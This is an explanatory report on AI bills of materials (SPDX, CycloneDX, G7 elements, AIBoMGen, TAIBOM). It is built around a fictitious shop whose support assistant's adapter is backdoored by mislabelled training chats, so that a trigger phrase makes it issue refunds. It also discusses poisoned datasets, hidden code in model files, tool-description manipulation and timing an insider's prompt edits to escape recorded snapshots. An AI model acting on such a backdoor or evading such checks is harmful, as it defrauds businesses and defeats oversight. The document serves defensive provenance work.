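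The links are recorded in different places. The pedigree field lists a model's ancestors, so the support adapter's would list general model 2.1. The training dataset appears in the model card, a structured description of the model. A general list of dependencies covers what the assistant needs to run. The formulation section can describe the training run as a task with inputs and outputs. A program that traces the corrupted dataset has to check all of these places, because two teams may well have used different ones.

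A bill can follow the format correctly and still have missing or wrong information. In OWASP CycloneDX's own example of a fine-tuned Llama model, the original model's Package URL has no version, so a reader could find that model's page but not the revision that was fine-tuned. Another example gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on a knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which doesn't include the score. A program that checks only a bill's structure would accept both examples.

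SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project. Its stable specification, version 3.0.1, covers AI models and datasets as well as ordinary software (SPDX, 2024). Version 3.0 is at the draft stage as an international standard and is meant to replace the version ISO adopted in 2021 (ISO, 2026). The project has also released a candidate for version 3.1, but warns that features may change before the stable release.

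Every link in SPDX is a separate record with a source, a target and a type. The shop's bill would have an entry for the adapter, an entry for the dataset, and a record of type "trainedOn" that joins them. Other types cover testing, runtime dependencies and descent from an earlier model. A program can therefore follow the whole graph by reading one kind of record. Version 3.0 had 59 relationship types, and Bennet counts 76 in the 3.1 candidate (*What's new in SPDX 3.1*, 2026). More types allow more precision, but they also make it more likely that two people will describe the same link differently.

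SPDX began as a way to record software licences, and its requirements still reflect that. SPDX's *AI* and *Dataset* require licence records for every model and every dataset. According to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, an unofficial summary, descriptive fields such as a model's type and limitations are optional. The shop could therefore produce a bill that satisfies the AI rules and contains complete licence information but no information about the adapter's training.

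### What conversion loses

A supplier may deliver its bill in one format while the customer's tools read the other. Names, versions, digests and licences should survive conversion because both formats have fields for them. Other information is likely to be lost where the formats' structures differ, though a good converter might avoid some of these losses. Published conversion tests on AI bills are hard to find.

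SPDX has separate relationship types for training and testing, whereas the CycloneDX model card puts training and evaluation datasets in one list. A converter that simply copies the datasets into that list loses the distinction. This matters when someone traces the effects of a corrupted dataset, because corrupted training data makes anything trained on it suspect, while corrupted test data affects only the evaluation scores.

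CycloneDX can attach a confidence interval and the name of a test subset to a score. SPDX stores scores as name-value pairs, so converting from CycloneDX to SPDX means moving the extra detail into free text. CycloneDX also has reserved labels that mark a file as a tokenizer or record a model's chat template, the pattern that arranges a conversation into the model's input. SPDX 3.0.1 has no equivalent labels, so a tokenizer may become an ordinary file after conversion.

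Conversion from CycloneDX to SPDX may lose the most information about outside services. The OWASP CycloneDX object model has a category for services alongside components. SPDX has no service profile before version 3.1, according to Bennet's list of new profiles. If a payments company ran the refund tool, a converter to SPDX 3.0.1 might record it as an ordinary software package, and a search for outside services would no longer find it.

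Conversion also invalidates the author's signature, even if the converter preserved every fact. The shop should keep the original and treat the converted copy as a working document.

### Components that are hard to list

Many companies use a model through a vendor's API and never receive the weights, so they can't compute a digest. In that case, both CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group want the bill's author to mark the digest as unknown. The bill can still record the vendor, the model's name and the version the vendor reports. If the vendor uses one name for whatever model is newest, the entry stays the same when the model changes. A dated version name is better, but the customer still has to trust the vendor not to change that version.

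The shop could send the vendor's model the same set of questions every day and compare the answers. Some variation in the answers is normal, but this would reveal a large change, though probably not a backdoor. The vendor could also supply its own bill of materials for the shop's bill to link to. CISA accepts linked bills if the recipient can open them, but warns that online services change so often that issuing a new bill for every change could overwhelm both the vendor and the customer.

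The shop can't list training data that the general model's developer hasn't disclosed. CISA asks whoever writes a bill to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding, which the 2021 text did not. The developer knows what it trained the model on and would have to write "withheld", while the shop can honestly write "unknown". Both formats let developers describe a dataset without releasing it. In CycloneDX they can name the dataset and classify it as private, and SPDX's dataset profile has a field for whether a dataset is public or restricted.

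Suppose researchers find malicious documents in a popular public dataset. The shop searches its bills and gets no match for the general model, but its training data may well include that dataset. A search tool should therefore return "unknown" rather than "not affected" for any model with undisclosed training data. That is the right answer for most open-weight models, though it will come up often enough to be annoying.

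A prompt's digest is easy to compute, but if the prompt changes daily, a bill that the shop generates with each monthly release will be wrong by the next day. One solution is to generate a new bill automatically with every prompt edit. Another is to give the prompt its own small bill and link to it from the main one. If the link gives only a location, the main bill and any signed approval of it stay valid however the prompt changes. If the link includes the small bill's digest, every edit requires a new main bill, which is more work but prevents an approval from covering a prompt that the approver never saw.

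Software often builds the prompt for each conversation by adding the date or the customer's order history to a fixed template. The finished prompts may all have different digests, so the bill should list the template with its digest and name the sources of the added text. It should also list a dated snapshot of the retrieval index each time the website team rebuilds it.

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that a bill has to track things that change while a system runs, such as retrained models and calls to outside services. Their software records the model's state before it loads, during the run and afterwards, and links a digest of the results to the bill. They tried it on a cancer-prediction job in a simulated research environment. Such a job has a clear start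 and end, so it is easy to tell when to take each record. The shop's assistant runs all day, so the shop would have to choose when to take them, and an insider who knew the timing could change the prompt just after one record and restore it before the next.

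## How a bill records access and controls

The online shop's inventory lists its refund tool by version and digest, but the entry doesn't show how much money the tool can send or who can edit its code. Both are matters of access, which covers who may change a component, who may read or use it, and what the component itself may reach (its access scope). These can differ widely within one system. Any customer may use the support assistant, only a few employees may change its adapter, and the assistant may be able to reach every order the shop has taken. An entry that reads "access: restricted" could refer to any of the three.

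An investigator needs records of write access to narrow down who could have tampered with a component, and records of read access to narrow down who could have copied or studied it. The investigator also needs to know the access scope, because it limits the damage that tampering can do.

### Who may change a component

Neither the G7 elements nor the two main formats have a standard field for the accounts that can change a component. They record who made it instead. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for a producer, CycloneDX has fields for a component's manufacturer, authors and supplier, and SPDX identifies creators, suppliers and distributors. These are often the wrong people to investigate after a suspicious change. An infrastructure administrator who never worked on the shop's adapter may be able to overwrite it, while the engineer who trained it may have left.

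The working group's security controls element comes closest. Its examples include access controls, administrative measures and role-based access, in which permissions belong to a job rather than a person. But the element describes which controls a company has, and an author can fill it in without saying how those controls are set. The shop could truthfully enter "role-based access" after giving all forty of its engineers the adapter editor role. For a dataset, an investigator could at least look up the labelling tool under the dataset's dependency relationship and start with the people who run the tool.

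A CycloneDX bill can name the people responsible for data. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* makes owners responsible for risk and appropriate access, stewards for the data's content and business rules, and custodians for safe storage and transport. An investigator could use these entries to find whom to contact about the fine-tuning dataset. However, the contractor who labels the chats probably has none of these roles, and there is no equivalent entry for a model's weights.

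The list of people who can write to a component therefore has to go into a custom property or a linked document. A CycloneDX property is a name with a value, and authors can invent the name without registering it. If one team writes "write-access" and another writes "editors", a program that searches for one will miss the other. Lists of individuals also go out of date when people change jobs. It is probably better to record the group with write access and link to the permission system, which holds the current membership. The shop should still keep a dated copy of that membership for each release, because the live system shows only current access and an investigator will want to know who could edit the adapter in September.

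### Who may read or use a component

SPDX has the most precise field for recording who may read something, though only for datasets. Its *ConfidentialityLevelType* defines four levels from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels security teams use to mark how widely people may share information. A "clear" dataset can go to anyone, and a "green" one to a community of peers and partners. An "amber" dataset can go only to specific organisations and those of their clients who need to know, and a "red" one only to named recipients. The level doesn't include the recipients' names, so a red dataset needs a separate list of them.

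In CycloneDX, the bill's author writes a dataset's classification as free text and can describe any sensitive data in a separate field. The shop can reuse the labels its staff already know, but a customer's program can't determine whether "internal" at the shop is stricter than "level 3" at a supplier. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's dataset sensitivity element mostly covers content, such as personal, financial or medical data. An author can use the description to mark the dataset as public or private, but this doesn't specify which employees may open it.

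Conditions of access can be complicated enough to need a custom field. Radanliev and colleagues, whose software is for research environments that hold sensitive data, added one to CycloneDX 1.5. The field describes the sources of the training data and the conditions for accessing them.

CycloneDX has a yes-or-no field for services called "authenticated", which records whether callers must prove their identity before using the service. The field can be "yes" even if the whole company shares one password. The G7 elements mention API authentication only as an example of a security control.

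A confidentiality label on a dataset doesn't pass automatically to a model trained on it. The shop may mark its support chats as confidential and then let every customer query an adapter that was trained on those chats and can occasionally repeat pieces of them. To show this in the bill, the bill's author would have to give the adapter its own label in a custom property.

### What a component may reach

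The G7 data flow element in the shop's bill would show that the assistant exchanges data with the payments service, but not what the assistant is allowed to do there, because looking up an order and paying out money can use the same data flow.

CycloneDX has a more detailed entry for services. OWASP CycloneDX describes these as external APIs that the software may call. Ecma International also allows services inside a company's own systems, so the shop can use the entry for its refund tool. The entry has fields for the addresses where programs call the service, the trust zone it sits in, and whether using it crosses a trust boundary, which separates systems that a company trusts to different degrees. For each kind of data, the entry must include a classification and the direction the data flows, and can also include its source and destination.

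Even a complete service entry could miss the change that matters most to the shop, when the refund tool goes from looking up orders to issuing refunds. To look up an order, the tool sends the payments service an order number and receives the details. To issue a refund, it sends an order number and an amount and receives a confirmation. Data flows both ways in each case. The entry's direction, address, trust zone and classification can all stay the same, so the permitted operations have to go into a custom property or a linked document.

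Without a service profile, SPDX 3.0.1 needs free text or a link even for the address.

### The G7 decision on autonomy

The harm a compromised system can do depends on more than its permissions. Two shops could run the same model with the same refund tool, but one lets the assistant send refunds itself while the other has it prepare them for an employee to approve. An attacker targeting the second shop would also have to fool the employee.

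The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for an AI system's level of decision-making or autonomy, but decided against a separate one. It thought the element could help people assess the impact of a damaging compromise and might become more relevant as AI agents develop. It also noted that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety requirements.

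That explanation doesn't cast doubt on whether the information would help an investigator. In practice, though, autonomy is hard to record because there is no agreed scale for it. The AI profile in SPDX 3.0.1 has a field for whether a system can act without human involvement, but it allows only yes, no and no assertion. The support assistant would get a "yes" whether it could refund $5 or $5,000 by itself. The shop would do better to record the approval rule. An auditor can check "an employee approves every refund above $50" against the payment records, which is hard to do with "medium autonomy".

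### The support assistant's access record

In September, shortly before the shop drew up its inventory, the refund tool was at version 1.3 and could only read orders. The assistant told customers whether they qualified for a refund, and an employee sent the money. The access record for that month, which is as fictitious as the inventory, might have looked like this:

| Component | Who may change it | Who may read or use it | What it may reach |
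|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Infrastructure administrators, by replacing the shop's copy | Anyone, because the weights are public | Nothing by itself |
| Adapter | AI team, infrastructure administrators | AI team; customers, through the assistant | Nothing by itself |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Data team, labelling contractor | Data team, AI team, contractor | Nothing by itself |
| System prompt | Product team | Product and support teams | Nothing by itself |
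| Retrieval index | Website team | Customers, through the assistant | Nothing by itself |
| Refund tool 1.3 | Payments team | The assistant, for a logged-in customer | That customer's orders, read only |

Only the refund tool can act on what the model writes, so it alone determines what the assistant can do to an order.

On 30 September the payments team gives the tool permission to issue refunds up to the price of the order, and the tool's version number becomes 1.4. Only the last entry in the table changes. The digests of the general model and the adapter still begin 4fa9 and c813, so a check on the model's digest alone would not detect the change. But the contractor's mislabelled chats are now much more dangerous. When a customer uses the special phrase, the tool now issues the refund itself, whereas in September an employee could catch the wrong answer before paying.

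A check that covers every component would detect the tool's new digest, but it would not distinguish the new power from a corrected spelling mistake. In some cases, a tool can gain power without any digest changing. Perhaps version 1.3 already contained the code for issuing refunds, but the payments service rejected those requests because the tool's credential, the secret key that identifies it, had read-only permission. An administrator of the payments service could then tick one box, and the tool would start issuing refunds without any change to the files in the inventory. To catch this, the shop has to treat the access record as a separate component with its own digest and approvals.

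Many companies connect tools of this kind through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server offers its functions to AI applications. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that the protocol distinguishes resources, which are read-only data sources, from tools, which let a model perform actions. If the shop had offered order look-ups as a resource, adding refunds would have required a visibly different kind of entry. In practice the distinction is less helpful, because many servers also offer look-ups as tools.

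### Permission contracts

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that whoever releases an AI component should state the permissions it needs in a "policy contract", such as access to outbound network connections, the file system or graphics processors. A CycloneDX bill would contain the contract, along with scan results and signatures, and a deployment gate would check the contract before admitting the component.

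Suppose the developer of the shop's general model states that the model needs a graphics processor, read access to its own folder and no network connection. The shop configures the machine that runs the model to allow only what it needs. If the model file contains hidden code that tries to send the shop's passwords to an outside server, the connection fails, even if no scanner found the code. A contract can therefore limit an attack that nobody has detected, which is an advantage over a signed claim that the file is safe.

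A publisher can still request more access than a model needs. A malicious one might claim that the model needs network access to download updates, and a busy approver might agree. The proposed permissions are also too coarse for the refund tool, which has to connect to the payments service whether it is reading an order or sending money. The shop would need to add business permissions such as "read orders" and "issue refunds". The position paper by Tan and colleagues includes a plan for testing the gate but no results, so it does not show how often contracts would be too broad or would break something useful.

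A publisher also can't know the folder names and addresses on a customer's machines. *AgentBound* (2025) therefore has the developer of a tool server declare only general capabilities in a manifest, such as reading files or connecting to a network. When an agent first uses the server, someone must narrow these to a particular folder and an exact web address. The system denies everything else by default. A developer whose server only ever contacts one address can put that address in the manifest, but permissions that change with every run need consent every time. Asking each time is safer than granting a standing permission to read the whole disk, though people who often see the same request may stop reading it.

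### Bills of materials for agents and tool servers

The permissions of AI tools matter more as companies use the tools to take actions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Several research groups have proposed bills that record what such tools can do.

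*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) presents a bill of materials for AI agents. It refers to existing bills for software and models, and adds the agent's autonomy level, tool permissions, memory, credential scope, logs, and the points at which a person must approve an action. Dutta and Moharir call it "authority drift" when what an agent can do changes while its model and code appear the same, as happened with the refund tool.

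They compared their format with earlier kinds of bill on 16 capabilities. Theirs scored 14, against 1 for a software bill and 1.5 for an AI bill of materials. They chose the capabilities themselves, which makes the margin less impressive. Thirteen of the 16 concern matters such as prompts, tools, permissions and logs, and they gave the earlier bills zero on all thirteen. The comparison identifies real gaps, but it can't show how much filling them would help an investigator.

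A second test is more relevant to the shop. Dutta and Moharir wrote bills for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, for example by adding tools, widening permissions, switching off logging or removing an approval step. Their program compared the old and new bills, found all 33 changes and classified each one correctly. A comparison of two structured records should manage this, since every change was already in the record. If the payments team widened the refund tool without updating the bill, the program would miss the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

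Their results also suggest that reviewers should pay more attention to changes than to overall risk ratings. When they scored the agents with a second formula, the two rankings were fairly similar (correlation 0.73), but the formulas gave an agent the same risk label only 46% of the time. A policy that blocks every agent labelled "high" would therefore depend heavily on the choice of formula, unlike one that holds any agent with a new permission to send money.

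*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes a bill for tool servers that records each tool's description, the inputs it accepts, which of those inputs are risky, and whether the tool supplies data, sends it somewhere or does both. The description belongs in the bill because the model uses it to choose a tool, so changing it can change the model's behaviour much as changing a prompt can. The inputs matter to the shop because "may issue refunds" could describe a tool that sends money only to the card that paid for the order, or one that accepts any account number the model supplies. An attacker who manipulates the assistant can profit far more easily from the second.

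Hao and Tan tested whether a program could find common security mistakes from these fields. For four kinds of mistake, including overly permissive inputs and missing logs, it achieved an F1 score of 0.727, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. After they made the servers safer, its findings fell from 27 to 16. Two other kinds of mistake, passing private data from one tool to another and letting text inside an image control a later action, don't show up reliably in a bill because they depend on what the agent does with the data it receives. To find these, the reviewer needs records of actual runs.

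*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) has the simplest format. Its sample entry for a file server lists two permissions, to read one folder and to write to another. The survey presents this "Agent Bill of Materials" as a concept, with no software to produce it, and it is not a standard. Still, each permission pairs an operation with a place, which is easy for a person to understand and for a program to compare. The shop could use this format today as a custom property, with "read: orders" and "refund: orders, up to the price paid".

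### Declared, granted and used permissions

An access record lists declared permissions, the ones its author wrote down. These can differ from granted permissions, which the payments service allows, and used permissions, which appear in the service's logs. In September the shop's bill might list the refund tool as able to read orders. The tool's credential might also let it issue refunds and edit customers' addresses, because an engineer copied the settings from another tool. The logs might show only that it read orders.

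To compare declared permissions with granted ones, the shop exports the credential's settings from the payments service and checks them against the bill. If the service grants a permission that the bill omits, the bill is out of date, someone made a mistake, or someone widened the tool's access without approval. The payments service should supply the export directly, because if the payments team writes both lists, one dishonest member can make them agree.

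With MCP servers, the granted permissions can be hard to determine. GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Almost all the applications that connect to such servers enable new tools automatically when the server adds them. An update that nobody at the company approved could therefore let an agent delete a code repository. A server that runs on an employee's own computer has the permissions of that employee's account, as *Detecting Shadow AI* points out, even if its listed tools need very few of them.

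User consent doesn't reliably keep the grants narrow either. MCP's specification requires applications to ask users before calling a tool, but *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) notes that the protocol can't enforce this. It describes how an agent's effective permissions gradually grow as users choose "Always Allow" or approve each request out of habit. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, adds that servers request more permissions for new features and keep them after the features are gone. It also warns that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of all its tools. The shop should therefore compare permissions for the whole assistant as well as for each tool. A tool that reads addresses and one that sends email may each be acceptable, but together they could leak the customer list.

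Comparing the permissions granted with those used shows which ones the shop could remove. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed. The vendor's figure may not be typical, but both findings suggest a large surplus of permissions.

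Logs are an imperfect guide to which permissions a component needs. If the shop removes every permission that has gone unused for ninety days, it may remove one that the finance team needs at the end of the year. With AI agents, the shop is also likely to make the opposite error, keeping a permission because the logs show regular use even though the agent could do without it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

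The most alarming mismatch is a use that the bill doesn't declare. If the refund tool pays out money in September, either the record is wrong or something has gone badly wrong with the tool. The shop can look for such cases in the payments service's logs, or place a program between the assistant and the tool to check each call before passing it on, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes. The paper also identifies checking calls by name as a weakness, because no central authority verifies that the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully describe their effects. For example, a tool called "check refund" could send a refund.

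MCP servers can attach hints about a tool's effects, but the server's operator writes them. It is also unclear whether agents heed them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of this. The bill should record a hint as the supplier's claim, and CycloneDX has a field for who supplied a piece of information. For any tool that moves money, the shop can compare the tool calls with its bank statements, which don't depend on the tool's name.

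### Whether an access record helps attackers

A complete access record would be useful to a criminal because it would show which contractor can edit the training data, which tool can send money and which payments go through without human approval. Attackers evidently value this kind of information. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists both discovering and modifying an agent's configuration.

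The risk of sharing the record depends mostly on who receives it. An outsider could learn a lot from it, while a payments engineer already knows what the refund tool can do and may be able to look up the rest. Withholding the record from the shop's own approvers and investigators would hinder them more than that engineer. The shop has much less reason to send customers the names of everyone who can edit the adapter, since customers can do little with the names and a criminal could use them to choose whom to bribe or trick.

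The shop can keep the full record and give customers a restricted version that lists the assistant's powers but marks the people and internal addresses as withheld. This version needs its own signature. CycloneDX has a field for Traffic Light Protocol labels, including a strict form of amber that limits information to the recipient's own organisation. Ecma International sets the default to "clear", so an author who forgets the label in effect allows anyone to share the material. The label is only an instruction, so a careless recipient can still forward the file.

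Another option is to put a link in the bill and keep the details behind a login. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows links in several elements, including data flow and security controls. As with a separately listed prompt, the link should include the document's digest. A digest normally reveals nothing about a long document, but it can give away a very short one. If the document contains only "refunds: yes" or "refunds: no", an outsider can compute both digests and see which matches. Adding a long random value to the document prevents this.

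The record can leave out much of the most sensitive material. Dutta and Moharir store digests of prompts instead of their text, and the scope of a credential instead of the credential itself. They also let people filling in the record mark fields as unknown, because they expect companies to reject any format that demands complete prompts or raw credentials. An attacker who steals such a record learns that a key to the payments service exists and what it can do, but does not get the key.

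The shop also has to control who can edit the bill. An engineer who can change both the refund tool's permissions and its declared scope can widen both to match, and comparing them won't reveal a problem. Someone outside the payments team should have to approve any change to the declared scope.

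## How bills are produced, how complete they are and who requires them

Requiring a second person to approve changes to a bill of materials only helps if the original bill was right. For a model from a public site, a program can write the bill afterwards from whatever the publisher put on the model's page. A company that trains its own model can record the training run as it happens. The online shop could use the first method for the general model it downloaded and the second for the adapter it trained.

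### Reconstructing a bill from a model's page

The OWASP AIBOM Generator is an open-source tool that produces a bill for a model on Hugging Face. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the user enters the model's name, and the tool collects metadata, the licence, configuration details, links and the model card (the publisher's description of the model) from the model's page. It arranges this information as a CycloneDX bill, leaves gaps where it finds nothing, and scores the bill out of 100 for completeness.

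The shop could run the tool on its general model without asking the developer for anything, but the tool only reads the page and can't check what happened during training. If the developer used forum posts but listed only an encyclopedia, the bill will leave out the forum posts. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of ALOHA, an academic tool that works in much the same way. ALOHA has to assume that the uploaded model matches the training process described on the page, so it can't detect a substituted model or an unreported processing step.

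The OWASP tool's score has five parts. Required fields, metadata and basic information about the model are worth up to 20 points each, the model card up to 30 and external links up to 10. For each part, the tool divides the number of fields it found by the number it looked for, then multiplies by the points available. It then takes 10% off the total if two or three critical fields are missing, or 20% if four or more are. It takes off another 5% if five or more fields of lesser importance are missing.

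### What 97,940 generated bills contain

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman started from a snapshot of 2,942,466 public model records on Hugging Face and generated a bill for each model with more than 100 downloads. Most of the resulting 97,940 bills were for models that generate text. The bills' scores averaged 54.3 and ranged from 46.6 to 68.7.

| Field | Share of bills that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, type, version and Package URL | 100% |
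| Supplier and primary purpose | 99.99% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
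| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training | 0% |

The average score overstates how complete the bills are, because every bill gets 20 points, whatever the publisher has disclosed, for four required fields that the generator can fill in by itself. These fields are the name of the bill's format, the format's version, the bill's serial number and the bill's own version number. The model card, which should contain most of the information specific to AI, earned on average less than a fifth of its 30 points.

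The bills name a dataset for 39% of models, which is the most important figure for tracing a corrupted dataset. A search of these bills could only return "unknown" for the other 61%. A match could still be ambiguous, because the name may not identify the version. The field-by-field results include no figure for digests, so they don't show how often someone could match a bill to the weights file on a server.

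The tool probably caused some of the gaps. Hugging Face's model card template has a section for intended use, so it is hard to believe that no publisher filled it in for any of the 97,940 models. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The zeros are therefore better evidence of what this tool can extract than of what publishers disclose. A better tool might also raise the other low figures, but nobody can say by how much without reading a sample of the pages.

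Publishers' habits also matter. Among models whose pages link to a research paper, 65% also name a dataset, against 35% of the rest. Of the 18,667 models in the sample with no licence, dataset or paper, only 2.87% have an entry for technical limitations. A company can use this when choosing a model, because a page that lacks one of these items is more likely to lack the others.

### How a complete bill can be false

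A bill can have an entry in every field and still be wrong. Almost every bill in the sample had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. A person would notice a placeholder at once, but a plausible false entry is much harder to spot, and it counts the same as a true one in a completeness score.

The score has little to do with security. Many of the 269 bills that reached the top score of 68.7 are for re-uploaded copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, often compressed to run on smaller machines. The uploader can copy the original's description word for word, and the bill would score just as well if the uploader had also put a backdoor in the weights.

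An uploader could also invent the missing information. The best model cards in the sample earned 15 of the 30 available points. Adding made-up datasets and limitations to an average card until it matched that score would gain about nine points before any penalties, and a language model could write the text in seconds. If the shop admitted only models above a certain score, it would favour that uploader over an honest one who left the fields blank.

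Bills can also become false without anyone intending to deceive. TechTarget's *Why CISOs should automate SBOM management with AI* points out that an ordinary software bill starts to diverge from the product as soon as a developer updates a dependency. A bill based on a model's page can instead be too new. If the publisher updates the page for version 2.2, a bill that the shop generates that day describes a newer model than the one on its server.

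If the bill contains digests, the shop can catch that mistake by comparing them. It can't check claims about training this way, because the weights don't show which data produced them, so somebody has to observe the training.

### Recording a bill during training

AIBoMGen is a training platform built at Ghent University and the Belgian research centre imec. It records the facts itself, so it doesn't depend on the engineer to report them honestly. A job goes through these steps:

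1. An engineer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data). The engineer can't submit code or log in to the training machine.
2. A scheduler gives the job to a worker machine, which downloads the inputs and trains the model inside a container, a software environment isolated from the rest of the machine.
3. The platform records the settings, the container's exact software image and the computing resources that the job uses.
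4. When training ends, the worker computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, both models and the performance results.
5. The worker puts those digests in an in-toto attestation and signs it, which ties this output to these inputs. It then writes a CycloneDX bill that refers to the attestation, and signs that too.
6. The worker uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded digest.

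If the shop had trained its adapter on such a platform, the AI team couldn't have used version 3 of the dataset and reported version 2, because the bill would contain the digest of the file that the worker received.

The buyer now has to trust the platform instead of the engineer. One key pair signs everything, so a dishonest administrator or anyone who steals the private key can produce a false bill that passes every check. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the platform as a neutral third party, perhaps backed by a government consumer protection agency. A company running it in-house would at least want its administrators to be independent of the team that trains the models.

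Other research systems, including Atlas and Laminator, use special hardware to attest which code ran. This reduces the need to trust administrators but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Vandendriessche and colleagues left out the hardware for now because it adds cost and ties the platform to particular machines.

AIBoMGen's guarantee comes from the ban on custom code. An engineer who could run any program on the worker could interfere with the recording or forge its output. The ban severely limits the platform, which handles only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) on tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow library. The shop couldn't train its language-model adapter there. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the platform a proof of concept and don't intend it for production.

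Producing the bill takes very little time. In tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card, training for 5 epochs took 13.1 seconds and producing the bill took 0.39 seconds, an overhead of about 3%. With 100 epochs, training took 230.8 seconds and the bill 0.38 seconds, an overhead of less than 0.2%.

The time stays flat because extra epochs don't make the files bigger. A large language model would take longer to process because the worker has to read every byte to compute a digest. At an assumed one gigabyte per second, 500 gigabytes of weights would take a little over eight minutes. That is negligible next to weeks of training, so the conclusion about overhead would probably hold for large models, but the experiment didn't test it.

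There is less evidence on tampering. Vandendriessche and colleagues write that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all the files it records, but they support this by describing types of attack and the defences against them, without reporting how many changes they made or how many the platform caught. The claim is still easy to accept for changes made after the worker computes the digests, because the altered file would fail the digest check.

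AIBoMGen can miss attacks that happen before it signs the bill. The platform checks a dataset's structure, but a poisoned dataset in the right format gets through. A starting model may contain hidden code that the safe-loading checks miss. An attacker who breaks out of the container could corrupt the record while the platform is making it. With the shop's mislabelled chats, AIBoMGen would have signed an accurate bill for a compromised adapter. The bill would still have been useful afterwards, because an investigator could rely on its link between the adapter and the dataset.

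### Passing claims along a chain

An AIBoMGen bill covers one training job on one platform, but the shop's assistant combines the work of several teams and an outside developer. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the separate claims made by these teams and the developer. TAIBOM, or Trusted AI Bill of Materials, comes from the University of Oxford and the British company NquiringMinds.

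Every component gets its own signed record, which refers to the records of the components that went into it. At the shop, the data team would sign a record for dataset 3 with its digest, source and licence. The AI team's record of the training run would refer to the dataset's record and to one for the training code. The adapter's record would refer to the training run, and the assistant's record to the adapter, its configuration and the code that serves it.

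A verifier starts with the assistant and works backwards, checking the signature and digest at each step. The verifier can see who vouched for each step without repeating the data team's work. TAIBOM adds these checks to what a single author's bill provides, and they matter most when the steps happen in different organisations.

The chain also helps with ordinary software flaws. Suppose researchers find that a version of a training library can silently corrupt weights. The library isn't on the machine that runs the assistant, so a scan of that machine won't find it. TAIBOM connects the training code to its own software bill and to databases of known flaws, so an investigator can trace the flaw from the library to the training run and then to the adapter.

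Safronov and colleagues compare their design, TAIBOM, with SPDX and CycloneDX, and probably overstate the difference. They write that SPDX can't distinguish the role of a dataset, such as training or testing, but SPDX 3.0.1 has separate relationship types for these roles. Both formats can also hold digests. The real difference is that TAIBOM requires a signature on every record in the chain, while SPDX and CycloneDX leave signing to the author.

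Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" does not mean secure, because the chain depends on honest dataset providers and uncompromised signing keys. They also leave recall for future work. When the shop discovers the contractor's bad labels, the data team's signature on dataset 3 is still valid, and so is every signature that builds on it. The shop needs a way to withdraw the first claim and warn everyone who relied on it. Otherwise, a gate that checks only signatures would keep admitting the adapter.

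Size is another problem, because some datasets run to petabytes. Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of the data blocks, which is weak protection against a careful attacker. Suppose the verifier checks a random 1% of blocks. If an attacker alters 250 documents in 250 different blocks, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.99^250, or about 8%. If all 250 documents fit in one block, the chance rises to 99%. An insider who knows which blocks the company signed can alter only the others. Since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, computing digests for the whole dataset seems worth the time.

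The paper has no measurements of speed or detection, so the case for TAIBOM rests on its design.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general legal duty to produce a bill of materials. It applies to products with digital elements, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. According to TechTarget, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. By 11 December 2027 they must include a machine-readable SBOM in each product's technical documentation. Penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

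The Act requires manufacturers to produce a software bill, but not to list models or datasets. It requires the bill to cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could comply without listing a deeper dependency, as Log4j often was. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the bill. The shop probably has no duty under the Act for an assistant it runs on its own website, but the makers of software it buys and installs may well.

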